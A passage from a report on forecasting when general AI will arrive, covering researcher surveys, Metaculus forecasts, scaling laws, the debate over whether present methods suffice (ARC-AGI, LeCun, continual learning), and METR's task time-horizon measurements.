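All three figures are fair summaries of the same opinions, yet they range from 20% to more than a third. The methods differ most in how they treat extreme answers. If the most skeptical researcher says 0.1% instead of 5%, the median stays at 20% and the mean falls only to 33%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 9%. This sensitivity is useful if the researcher has good reason to say 0.1% rather than 5%, but if the researcher is merely overconfident, it lets one careless answer lower the whole forecast.

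Adamczewski could not apply the geometric mean of odds directly to the survey, because many respondents gave 0% or 100% for some year, and a single 0% makes the pooled figure 0% regardless of the other answers. Capping extreme answers made the method usable, but the result then depended largely on the choice of cap. Caps at roughly 10% and 90% gave a result close to the plain mean that AI Impacts uses. The plain mean therefore in effect ignores how far answers fall below 10% or rise above 90%. Adamczewski thinks this is a lot to ignore, since the survey asked half its respondents directly for their 10% and 90% dates.

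Averaging the years instead of the probabilities is no better, because the analysts recorded answers of "never" as 100 million years, and a few of these put the average date absurdly far in the future.

The two remaining options, the mean and the median of the probabilities, give similar 50% dates in the survey data, but the median curve starts lower than the mean curve and ends higher. A minority who think HLMI is close raise the mean in the early years, and a minority who doubt it will ever come lower it in the later ones. With the mean, the probability of FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

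The median also misleads when a group splits into camps, as this one does over FAOL. When asked about 2080 or 2100, one large cluster of respondents is almost sure that FAOL will be feasible by then, and another is almost sure that it won't. If 49 people in 100 are certain of something and 51 are certain of the opposite, the median matches the larger camp's view, and it would flip if two people changed sides. The mean at least reflects the even split. Adamczewski chose the median for his summary but says he has very little confidence that it improves on the mean.

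His summary, which combines the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the one published for HLMI from the same survey. Almost all of the difference comes from including the FAOL answers, because when he analyzes the two questions separately, his methods give nearly the same 50% dates as the original analysis. The choice of pooling method has more effect on the 20% and 80% dates, so it matters to a government worried about early arrival.

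### Where the 13 years came from

The shift between 2022 and 2023 is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues tested the answers given in years and found that the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved about 12.5 years closer (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4), and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) about 38 years closer (interval 13 to 62).

The sample had also changed. The 2022 survey went to authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey added four more venues. If authors at the new venues expected general AI sooner, the date could have moved without anyone changing their mind. Grace and colleagues checked this by comparing 2023 responses from the original two conferences with those from the added venues. The two groups' HLMI dates differed by three months and their FAOL dates by about six years, so the wider sample explains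 almost none of the 13-year shift in HLMI and at most a small part of the 48-year shift in FAOL. However, conferences take in new authors every year, and the team did not resurvey the same people, so some of the change could still come from newcomers who already had earlier dates in mind.

Most of the shift, though, must be a change of opinion, and the obvious events between the two surveys are the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. ChatGPT was a fairly modest technical advance. OpenAI further trained a kind of language model it already offered to developers, using people's judgments of its answers, so that it would follow instructions and hold a conversation. Anyone who had worked closely with such models had seen most of its abilities before. GPT-4 was a bigger step. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while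 the model behind ChatGPT had scored around the bottom 10%. This was good evidence that developers could still get large, broad gains by continuing with the same approach.

ChatGPT drew far more attention than its technical novelty would explain. Within a year, two open letters about the dangers of AI had drawn many signatures, and governments had begun to draft rules. Such attention can expose people to evidence they lacked, such as a robotics researcher who had never tried a large language model, though it isn't itself evidence about what AI can do. It also attracts money and talent, and a forecaster who expects more of both should predict that general AI will arrive earlier.

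The questions about single tasks give some idea of which influence was stronger. If researchers were reacting to what the new models could do, their forecasts should have moved most for tasks that involve language. Grace and colleagues report a separate test for each of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, again using the answers given in years. Seven of the 32 shifts pass the usual test of statistical significance, when chance alone would produce one or two. All seven were toward earlier dates, and five of them concern language or speech. The date for writing a best-selling novel moved six years closer, and the date for giving good answers to questions that have no settled answer moved five. Folding laundry, assembling LEGO and beating professionals at video games barely moved. This looks like a response to what the models had shown. General excitement about AI would have lifted the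 robots too. (One robot did benefit, by three and a half years: the one that has to outrun people in a five-kilometer race.)

The size of the shifts is more puzzling, because respondents changed their forecasts for HLMI much more than their forecasts for particular abilities on the way to it. They cut about a third off the time they expected until HLMI. The same cut to a task ten years away would have been more than three years, but across all 32 tasks, the combined forecast moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 tasks moved later.

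The shift in forecasts could be a reasonable response to GPT-4. Its most striking feature was that a single model could do so many different things, which bears more on general AI than on any one task. But publicity would produce the same shift, since people who have never worked out a date for HLMI are easily swayed by a year of widespread talk about it. Grace and colleagues did not ask people why they had changed their minds, so the survey can't separate the two explanations.

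### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did give reasons. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks. In a *New York Times* interview published on May 1, 2023, as he left Google, Hinton said he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even further, but no longer thought so. A few days later he estimated 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

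Hinton's reasons came from comparing neural networks with the brain and had little to do with ChatGPT's popularity. He had spent decades trying to make the networks more like the brain because he assumed this would improve them, but by 2023 he suspected that they already learned better than the brain did. He estimated that a model like GPT-4 had at most about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet held far more knowledge than any one person. He also pointed out that a thousand copies of a digital model can each train on different data and then share everything they have learned, whereas people can pass on knowledge only slowly, by talking and writing.

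The argument about copies is hard to dispute. The argument about connections is weaker, because such a model is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The number of facts it holds shows that it stores knowledge efficiently, but a person learns a new skill from far fewer examples, and general AI may need that ability more.

Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that he now believed it could come within a few years or decades. He changed his mind after seeing systems such as ChatGPT handle language well enough for people to mistake them for a human, which he had not expected so soon.

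Both men gave wide ranges, so they had become less confident that AGI was far off but were still not confident that it was near. Their reasons deserve more weight than their fame. News coverage also favors experts who change their minds, so two well-known cases are weak evidence of how many others did. Both men spoke out before October 2023, so their warnings were part of the publicity that the survey's respondents had been hearing.

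### After 2023

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, with 1,580 researchers who had published at top AI venues. The title of its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that the dates moved earlier again. Grace and her team have kept the questions almost identical from year to year, so framing effects remain but should distort each survey in much the same way. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single date. At the end of October 2025, when the answers were about a year old, Grace was still promising the results soon.

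Forecasts on Metaculus, which anyone can enter and revise at any time, have no such delay. Its main question on general AI asks when someone will publicly announce a single system that can do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which expert judges use text, images and sound to try to tell it from a person
- assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, using a robot body
- score at least 75% in every subject of a broad test of academic knowledge, and 90% on average
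- solve 90% of a set of interview-style programming problems at the first attempt

Metaculus has a separate question on "weakly general" AI, which doesn't require a robot and has easier tests, so a "Metaculus date for AGI" in a news story may refer to either question.

When the main question opened in 2020, the median forecast was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. Grace and colleagues note in the journal version of their paper that the median was 2039 by early 2023 and 2031 by January 2025. The median expected wait fell from 16 years to six, even though the question's conditions did not get any easier.

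The earlier part of the fall is better evidence of ChatGPT's effect. If the forecasters' median started near 2070, it had already dropped by about 30 years when ChatGPT had been out for a few months at most. Unless nearly all of that drop came in those few months, the forecasters moved well before the researchers did, since the AI Impacts survey of summer 2022 still gave 2060 for HLMI. Hobby forecasters had probably been reacting to each new model as it came out, while most researchers were busy with their own specialties. If so, ChatGPT mattered less as new evidence than as a way of bringing existing evidence to researchers who had not been following it.

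This doesn't show that the Metaculus forecasters are right. They choose to take part, many read the same blogs and each other's comments, and no one can check their accuracy on this question until it resolves. The two groups were also forecasting different events, since a system could meet all four Metaculus conditions long before it qualified as HLMI.

Researchers and forecasters also gave their estimates in different years. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues contrasted the researchers' estimate of 2047 with prediction markets and compute-based models, whose central estimates fall in the 2030s. But the researchers gave their estimate in October 2023, before the reasoning models of 2024 and later developments. The survey's age may therefore explain part of the gap.

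## The dispute over whether present methods are enough

Between 2022 and 2025 many researchers at the leading AI companies believed, as Cotra had assumed, that present methods with enough compute would produce general AI. Their argument had four premises:

1. Adding compute and data keeps improving models.
2. The improvements carry over to tasks unlike those in the training data.
3. The remaining gaps, such as lasting memory and learning on the job, yield to the same methods.
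4. Chips, power, data and money can keep growing for long enough.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that present methods are enough in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He judged that models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and he expected a similar jump by 2027. Part of it would come from compute and better algorithms, and the rest from "unhobbling", his word for changes such as tools and longer memory that let a model use abilities it already has.

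Someone can find every premise likely and still doubt the conclusion. If each has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. The fourth premise could fail for lack of money or power, which, unlike a failure of the others, would delay AGI without showing that it requires a new idea.

### What a scaling law predicts

The first premise rests on a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

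L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, the average penalty for the model's predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word). The penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 and the other constants at A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

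Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Multiplying both numbers by ten takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss to 1.81. That halves the avoidable loss, the part above E, and raises the probability the model typically assigns to the right token from about 14% to about 16%.

Scaling laws have a good record of predicting a model's loss. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the few inputs to AGI forecasts that have real predictive value.

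But the formula predicts only the loss. A forecaster can't use it to work out whether a gain of two percentage points in predicting the next token will barely change a model or enable it to pass a bar exam. The formula also describes only text like the training text, so it can't show how the model will do on unfamiliar problems, and it assumes that D tokens are available for training. Aschenbrenner relied on a judgment about past models to get from lower loss to comparisons with preschoolers and high-school students, and he had to assume that the pattern would continue.

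### Running out of text

The supply of text looked like the weakest point of the first premise. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate adjusted for quality and for the value of repeated training on the same text. If the trends of the time continued, developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

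Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 300 trillion tokens would support a training run of roughly 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than a thousand times the usual estimates for GPT-4. The limit therefore left room for some large increases in training compute, but after them D, the number of training tokens, would stop growing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done as much as anyone to promote scaling, told a conference in December 2024 that training on ever more internet text would end because there is only one internet.

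The obvious reply is to have models write more text. But Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Nature* that when they trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output, the models gradually lost the rarer parts of the original data and then broke down. Developers can avoid this by keeping the human text and adding only model output that passes a check. A proof checker can verify a proof and a test suite can verify a program, but no program can verify a business plan or a biography. How well this approach works therefore depends on how much of general intelligence a model can learn from problems with checkable answers.

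### How reasoning models changed the first premise

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train such a model by having it attempt problems with checkable answers, many times each. They then use reinforcement learning to strengthen the reasoning that led to correct answers. o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that raised its base model's score on the same kind of exam from 16% to 71%, using reinforcement learning alone.

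These results gave developers two more ways to use compute: reinforcement learning and longer thinking when the model answers. The shortage of text mattered less because the model's own attempts served as training data. The first premise became easier to defend, partly because it had become a more modest claim. In 2022 it meant that bigger models trained on more text would keep getting better, but by 2025 it meant only that at least one known way of using more compute would keep improving models.

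The new methods had a shorter track record than scaling laws, and early studies gave reasons for doubt. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. Reasoning models beat the base models they came from when each had one attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and often did better. This suggested that reinforcement learning made models better at finding answers they could already produce, without expanding the range of problems they could solve. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) raises a related worry, that reinforcement learning on top of a fixed base model may bring diminishing returns, but still treats that year's growth in time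 horizons, the length of task that AI can complete, as a sign of continued fast progress.

The idea that the base model sets a ceiling on what a reasoning model can do looks much weaker now. By late 2026 reasoning models had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A base model might in principle write such a proof by luck, but it would need so many attempts that the possibility makes no practical difference. In fields with checkable answers, the first premise has held up better than most of its critics expected.

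### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, disputed the second premise. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a high score on a familiar task shows little about intelligence, because a developer can achieve one with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system picks up new skills. On this view, a language model could keep improving at everything people have written about and still fail at an unfamiliar problem.

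Chollet built a test to match, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, each pair with a "before" and an "after". The solver must work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. A rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, or to drop each object until it hits something. The puzzles need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas of objects, number and symmetry, which young children have. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old puzzles helps little.

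For years the results supported Chollet. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, while simple programs that tried combinations of rules by brute force scored up to 50%. In June 2024, ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet set up with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop to run the tests, said that progress toward AGI had stalled and that the public was still convinced scaling alone would achieve it.

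Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on a set of 100 puzzles that ARC Prize had kept off the internet. A second run, with 172 times the compute, scored 87.5%. The model produced six attempts at each puzzle in the first run and 1,024 in the second. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) put the cost at $26 a puzzle for the first run and $4,560 for the second, using prices the foundation has since revised. Paying a person to solve a puzzle costs about $5. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. It released a different version the next April.

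Chollet called o3's result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, and he also took it as proof that he had been right about scaling. He wrote that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to that score, so further progress depended on new ideas. In his view, a plain language model stores a huge number of small programs and can retrieve the one a prompt requires, but cannot combine several into a new one. He guessed that o3 did combine them, by searching through many possible chains of thought and picking the best.

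People who think present methods are enough could read the same result as support for their view, because developers can also scale reinforcement learning and longer thinking. The search that Chollet imagined may not have been necessary either. DeepSeek's engineers tried tree search while building their reasoning model, found that it didn't help much, and got long chains of reasoning simply by rewarding correct answers. If reasoning models count as a conceptual advance, then the plain scaling of 2022 was not enough, but the advance took less than two years after ChatGPT, and several companies made it almost at once. That speed matters to forecasters, who need to estimate how long the next such advance would take.

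### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

Chollet did not think o3 was AGI. It still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to score under 30% on the next version of the test, where he expected a smart person to score over 95%. As he predicted, the released o3 did poorly on that version, ARC-AGI-2, scoring about 3%. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the same format but has rules that interact in more complicated ways. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report a top score of 24% in the 2025 competition, whose entrants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. Most of the progress came from what they call refinement loops, in which a system writes a candidate solution, checks it against the examples and revises it.

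A year later the winning score was 91.25%, and four teams had passed 85%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a player who gets no instructions and has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. At each step the player sees only a 64 by 64 grid of colored cells and a set of legal moves. The score depends both on success and on how many actions the player takes on each level compared with people on their first try, so a model that wins by trying everything gets little credit.

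The table shows scores on games that ARC Prize has not published. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and compresses it when it gets too long.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
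| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The first two rows come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the September row from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December rows from Faisal. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median for each level from those who finished it.

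A skeptic can point out that models did very badly on every version of ARC-AGI at first, and argue that a system able to adapt to novelty would not need months of its developers' work to cope with a new kind of puzzle. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two of the best models, on games that untrained people could play. Developers may since have trained their models on similar games, which would make a high score less impressive.

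That can't be the whole explanation, though. Zeng and colleagues left existing models' parameters unchanged and built a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the published games, up from 13% with the official setup. The model could already learn the games in July but lacked a good way to organize its work. People designed that harness, so they deserve part of the credit. But two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with only the standard harness, working out its own shorthand for the rules as it played.

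Each version of ARC-AGI has also lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years and ARC-AGI-2 less than two. On ARC-AGI-3, models went from almost nothing to a nearly perfect score in six months. If developers have to work on every new kind of problem before a model can handle it, then the second premise is false as its supporters first meant it, but this matters less as the work gets faster.

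Chollet's objection is therefore much weaker, at least for problems with definite rules and goals. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games are small and closed and the same action always has the same effect, unlike in most of life. Toby Walsh, whose 2017 survey put human-level AI in the 2060s, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* (2026) that the test measures one part of intelligence. Because AGI is supposed to be general, he said, there will probably never be a single test for it.

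### LeCun and the missing world model

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, doubts the second premise for another reason. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), written while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he argued that an intelligent agent needs a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the effects of its actions before it takes them. Children build one by watching and touching things, long before they can read. LeCun thinks that a system trained to predict text learns only a poor substitute, so he expects that its skill with words won't carry over to acting in the world. He proposed training networks on video to predict an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every pixel.

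LeCun also argued mathematically that models that write one token at a time should almost always fail at long reasoning. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and later tokens never bring it back, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000.

LeCun's arithmetic is right, but this part of his case has failed because he assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Reasoning models routinely notice mistakes and go back, and they now reach correct answers after chains of thought far longer than 10,000 tokens.

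LeCun's claim about world models is harder to judge. ARC-AGI-3 requires almost exactly what he said was missing, since a player has to learn how an unfamiliar environment responds and then plan in it. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and planned with them. When the foundation let it run code, it wrote a route finder for a maze game with guards, then a combat solver, then a model of the patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what it saw. LeCun seems to have been right that an agent needs a world model, but wrong that language models couldn't make one. However, the games use grids of colored cells, which are far easier to describe as rules than a kitchen or a building site.

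The research LeCun favors may still matter most for robots, and his objection is stronger against HLMI, which includes physical work, than against thresholds for office work. But even for robots, the panel behind the AAAI (2025) report, a review of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, saw no intrinsic obstacle to human-level performance and thought researchers might already have some or most of the building blocks.

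### Learning on the job

By 2025, people who thought present methods were enough worried most about the objection that models don't keep learning after training. A company trains a model, fixes its parameters and then sells it, so whatever the model works out during one conversation is gone by the next unless someone writes it down.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, focused on AI's inability to learn on the job in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (June 2025). After many hours of trying to get language models to help with his work, he found that they did many tasks about as well as a new hire but never got better at them, whereas an employee becomes valuable by building up context and learning from failures. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away at the first mistake, and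 giving the next student written notes, which could never be good enough. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that October that AGI was about a decade away, and he listed continual learning among the missing capabilities. He also criticized the way reasoning models learn. After a long attempt at a problem, the only feedback is whether the final answer was right, and training then reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including the mistaken ones. He said that people instead review what they did and keep the good parts.

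Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, went further, telling Patel in September 2025 that large language models were a dead end. Supporters of scaling often quote his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods using more compute beat methods built on human knowledge. But Sutton argued that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen, and that because they have no goal in the world, nothing that happens there can surprise or correct them.

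Reinforcement learning partly answers Sutton's objection, because a reasoning model has a goal during training and gets feedback on whether it succeeded. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which Sutton wrote with the DeepMind researcher David Silver, praises AlphaProof, a system that began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million of its own. This example supports the other side, because companies now train language models the same way, first by imitation and then through experience. Sutton's remaining complaint, which Patel shares, is that the models stop learning once they are released.

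Aschenbrenner had expected a simple fix, in which a model would read a company's documents and messages into a very long working memory, much as a new employee gets up to speed. The results on ARC-AGI-3 are the best evidence so far that this can work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better once it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. With the adapter, Astra's score barely depended on its reasoning setting. It scored 96.7% on the lowest of six settings, which was higher than its score on the highest setting without the adapter.

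Good notes can also contribute a lot to an agent's performance. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on a freely available Chinese model, whose agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. Frieder credits many small choices in design and training rather than any single one.

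None of this fully answers Patel's objection. A game on ARC-AGI-3 takes an ordinary person minutes, and its rules fit in a few lines. Patel was thinking of months of work, in which a person picks up habits and judgment that nobody can write down. Playing the saxophone takes that kind of learning, but it's unclear how much office work does. If most of what office workers learn can be written in notes, longer memory will be enough. Otherwise, models will have to update their parameters as they work without losing what they already know, a problem researchers have struggled with for decades. The objection is weaker than in 2025, but nobody has yet tested an AI in a job for long enough to answer it.

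### How long the growth can last

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) examined the fourth premise for Epoch AI by considering power, chip production, data and the delays inside very large computing clusters. They concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times GPT-4's, should be possible by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest limits. The estimate doesn't settle whether investors would pay for such a run, which would need equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

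The premise can't hold for long after that. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and five more years at that rate would mean another thousandfold increase. If a training run cost $100 billion in 2030, and compute per dollar doubled every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, a run a thousand times larger in 2035 would cost about $25 trillion, roughly a quarter of the world's annual output. So if present methods need far more compute than developers can buy by the early 2030s, progress will depend on better algorithms and cheaper chips.

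Better algorithms may be enough by then, and repeating a result already costs far less than achieving it first. Astra's run with the standard harness cost about $26,000, while Frieder's system played its games on a single graphics card in nine hours. The two played different games under different rules, so their scores aren't directly comparable, and the Chinese model behind Frieder's system still needed expensive training. But the comparison suggests that a shortage of compute would slow the development of new abilities more than their spread.

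### What the AAAI respondents doubted

Critics of the view that present methods are enough often cite a survey that the AAAI published with its review in March 2025. Of those who answered the relevant question, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the survey supplemented the work of 24 experienced researchers, who examined 17 topics. The researchers listed much the same shortcomings that LeCun and Patel stressed: long-term planning, continual learning, memory for past events, causal reasoning and contact with the physical world.

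The finding that 76% of AI researchers doubt that scaling present methods will produce AGI may be based on fewer than the 475 people usually cited. AAAI let respondents choose which themes to answer, and only 31% chose the one on robots and other embodied AI. If the AGI theme worked the same way, the 76% covers only those who cared enough about AGI to choose it.

The wording matters more than the sample. "Current AI approaches" could mean bigger language models or all of machine learning, and reasoning models were so new in early 2025 that some respondents would have counted them and others not. "Scaling up" may or may not include the small technical improvements that come with every new model. "Unlikely" is also broad enough that someone who saw a 30% chance that current approaches would suffice could honestly choose it.

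The question also didn't ask for a date. A researcher can think that AGI needs a new idea and expect someone to have it within three years, as happened with reasoning models, if they count as a new idea. The 76% is therefore poor evidence about when respondents expected AGI, and is compatible with the AI Impacts date of 2047 for HLMI or even a much earlier one. It is good evidence that most respondents didn't accept the version of the sufficiency argument they knew.

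The ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table and the theorems all came later. ARC-AGI-3 measures two of the weaknesses on the panel's list, planning and causal reasoning in unfamiliar settings. Continual learning and the physical world are still open questions, and a new survey would be more useful if it had a separate question for each weakness.

### Who has changed their mind

ARC Prize's expectations have shifted the most visibly. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, the foundation expected that even a model that won a game would still need far more exploration than a person. It now reports that a leading model, once it understands a game, usually plays about as efficiently as people do, and calls Astra a step change.

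*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, earlier than the date he gave in 2025 for AI that merely learns on the job. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, complains that many people who shortened their forecasts in the fall of 2026 were catching up with evidence they should have used months before. Karpathy's way of working changed faster than his forecast. He wrote in January 2026 that he had left about 20% of his programming to AI agents in November and about 80% in December. But this is evidence about programming, where a machine can check the work, and his doubts were about AI's ability to learn.

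Some at OpenAI think the dispute is settled. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said at the release of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By this report's definition, his claim is premature, since success at games, proofs and programming doesn't establish that a system can do the great majority of cognitive work. LeCun, who thinks present methods are not enough, left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models.

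In 2024, Chollet proposed a test to settle the matter, writing that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. If ordinary people also find those tasks hard, ARC-AGI-4 will not measure the gap that Chollet described.

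## Dates drawn from the length of tasks AI can finish

A forecaster can avoid the sufficiency question by measuring what AI systems do, plotting the results over time and extending the line. This requires a measure on which models don't reach the maximum score within a year or two. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, proposed the time horizon. It is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The AI Futures Project considers METR's trend flawed but still the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate programming.

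### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method in detail.

1. Time people on a set of tasks. The first set had 170, mostly in software. They took people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. One three-second task was to pick out the shell script from four file names, and one eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher's estimate where there are none.
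2. Run an AI agent (a model with tools and software that lets it act over many steps) about eight times on each task. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Fit a curve that links the chance of success to the task's length.
4. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve in step 3 is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

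The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI agent works on them, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. At a 50% horizon, an agent's chance of success can still differ widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

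Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

### The trend since 2024

In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019, the same as the old tasks gave by then. But recent growth was faster on the enlarged set, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 on the old tasks, and every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109.

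Some of that steepening came from the choice of tasks. On the new set, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimate also depends on the period measured. Redwood Research, using the old tasks in August 2025, put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. All these doubling times are shorter than seven months, but they range from about three months to six.

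| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
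| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

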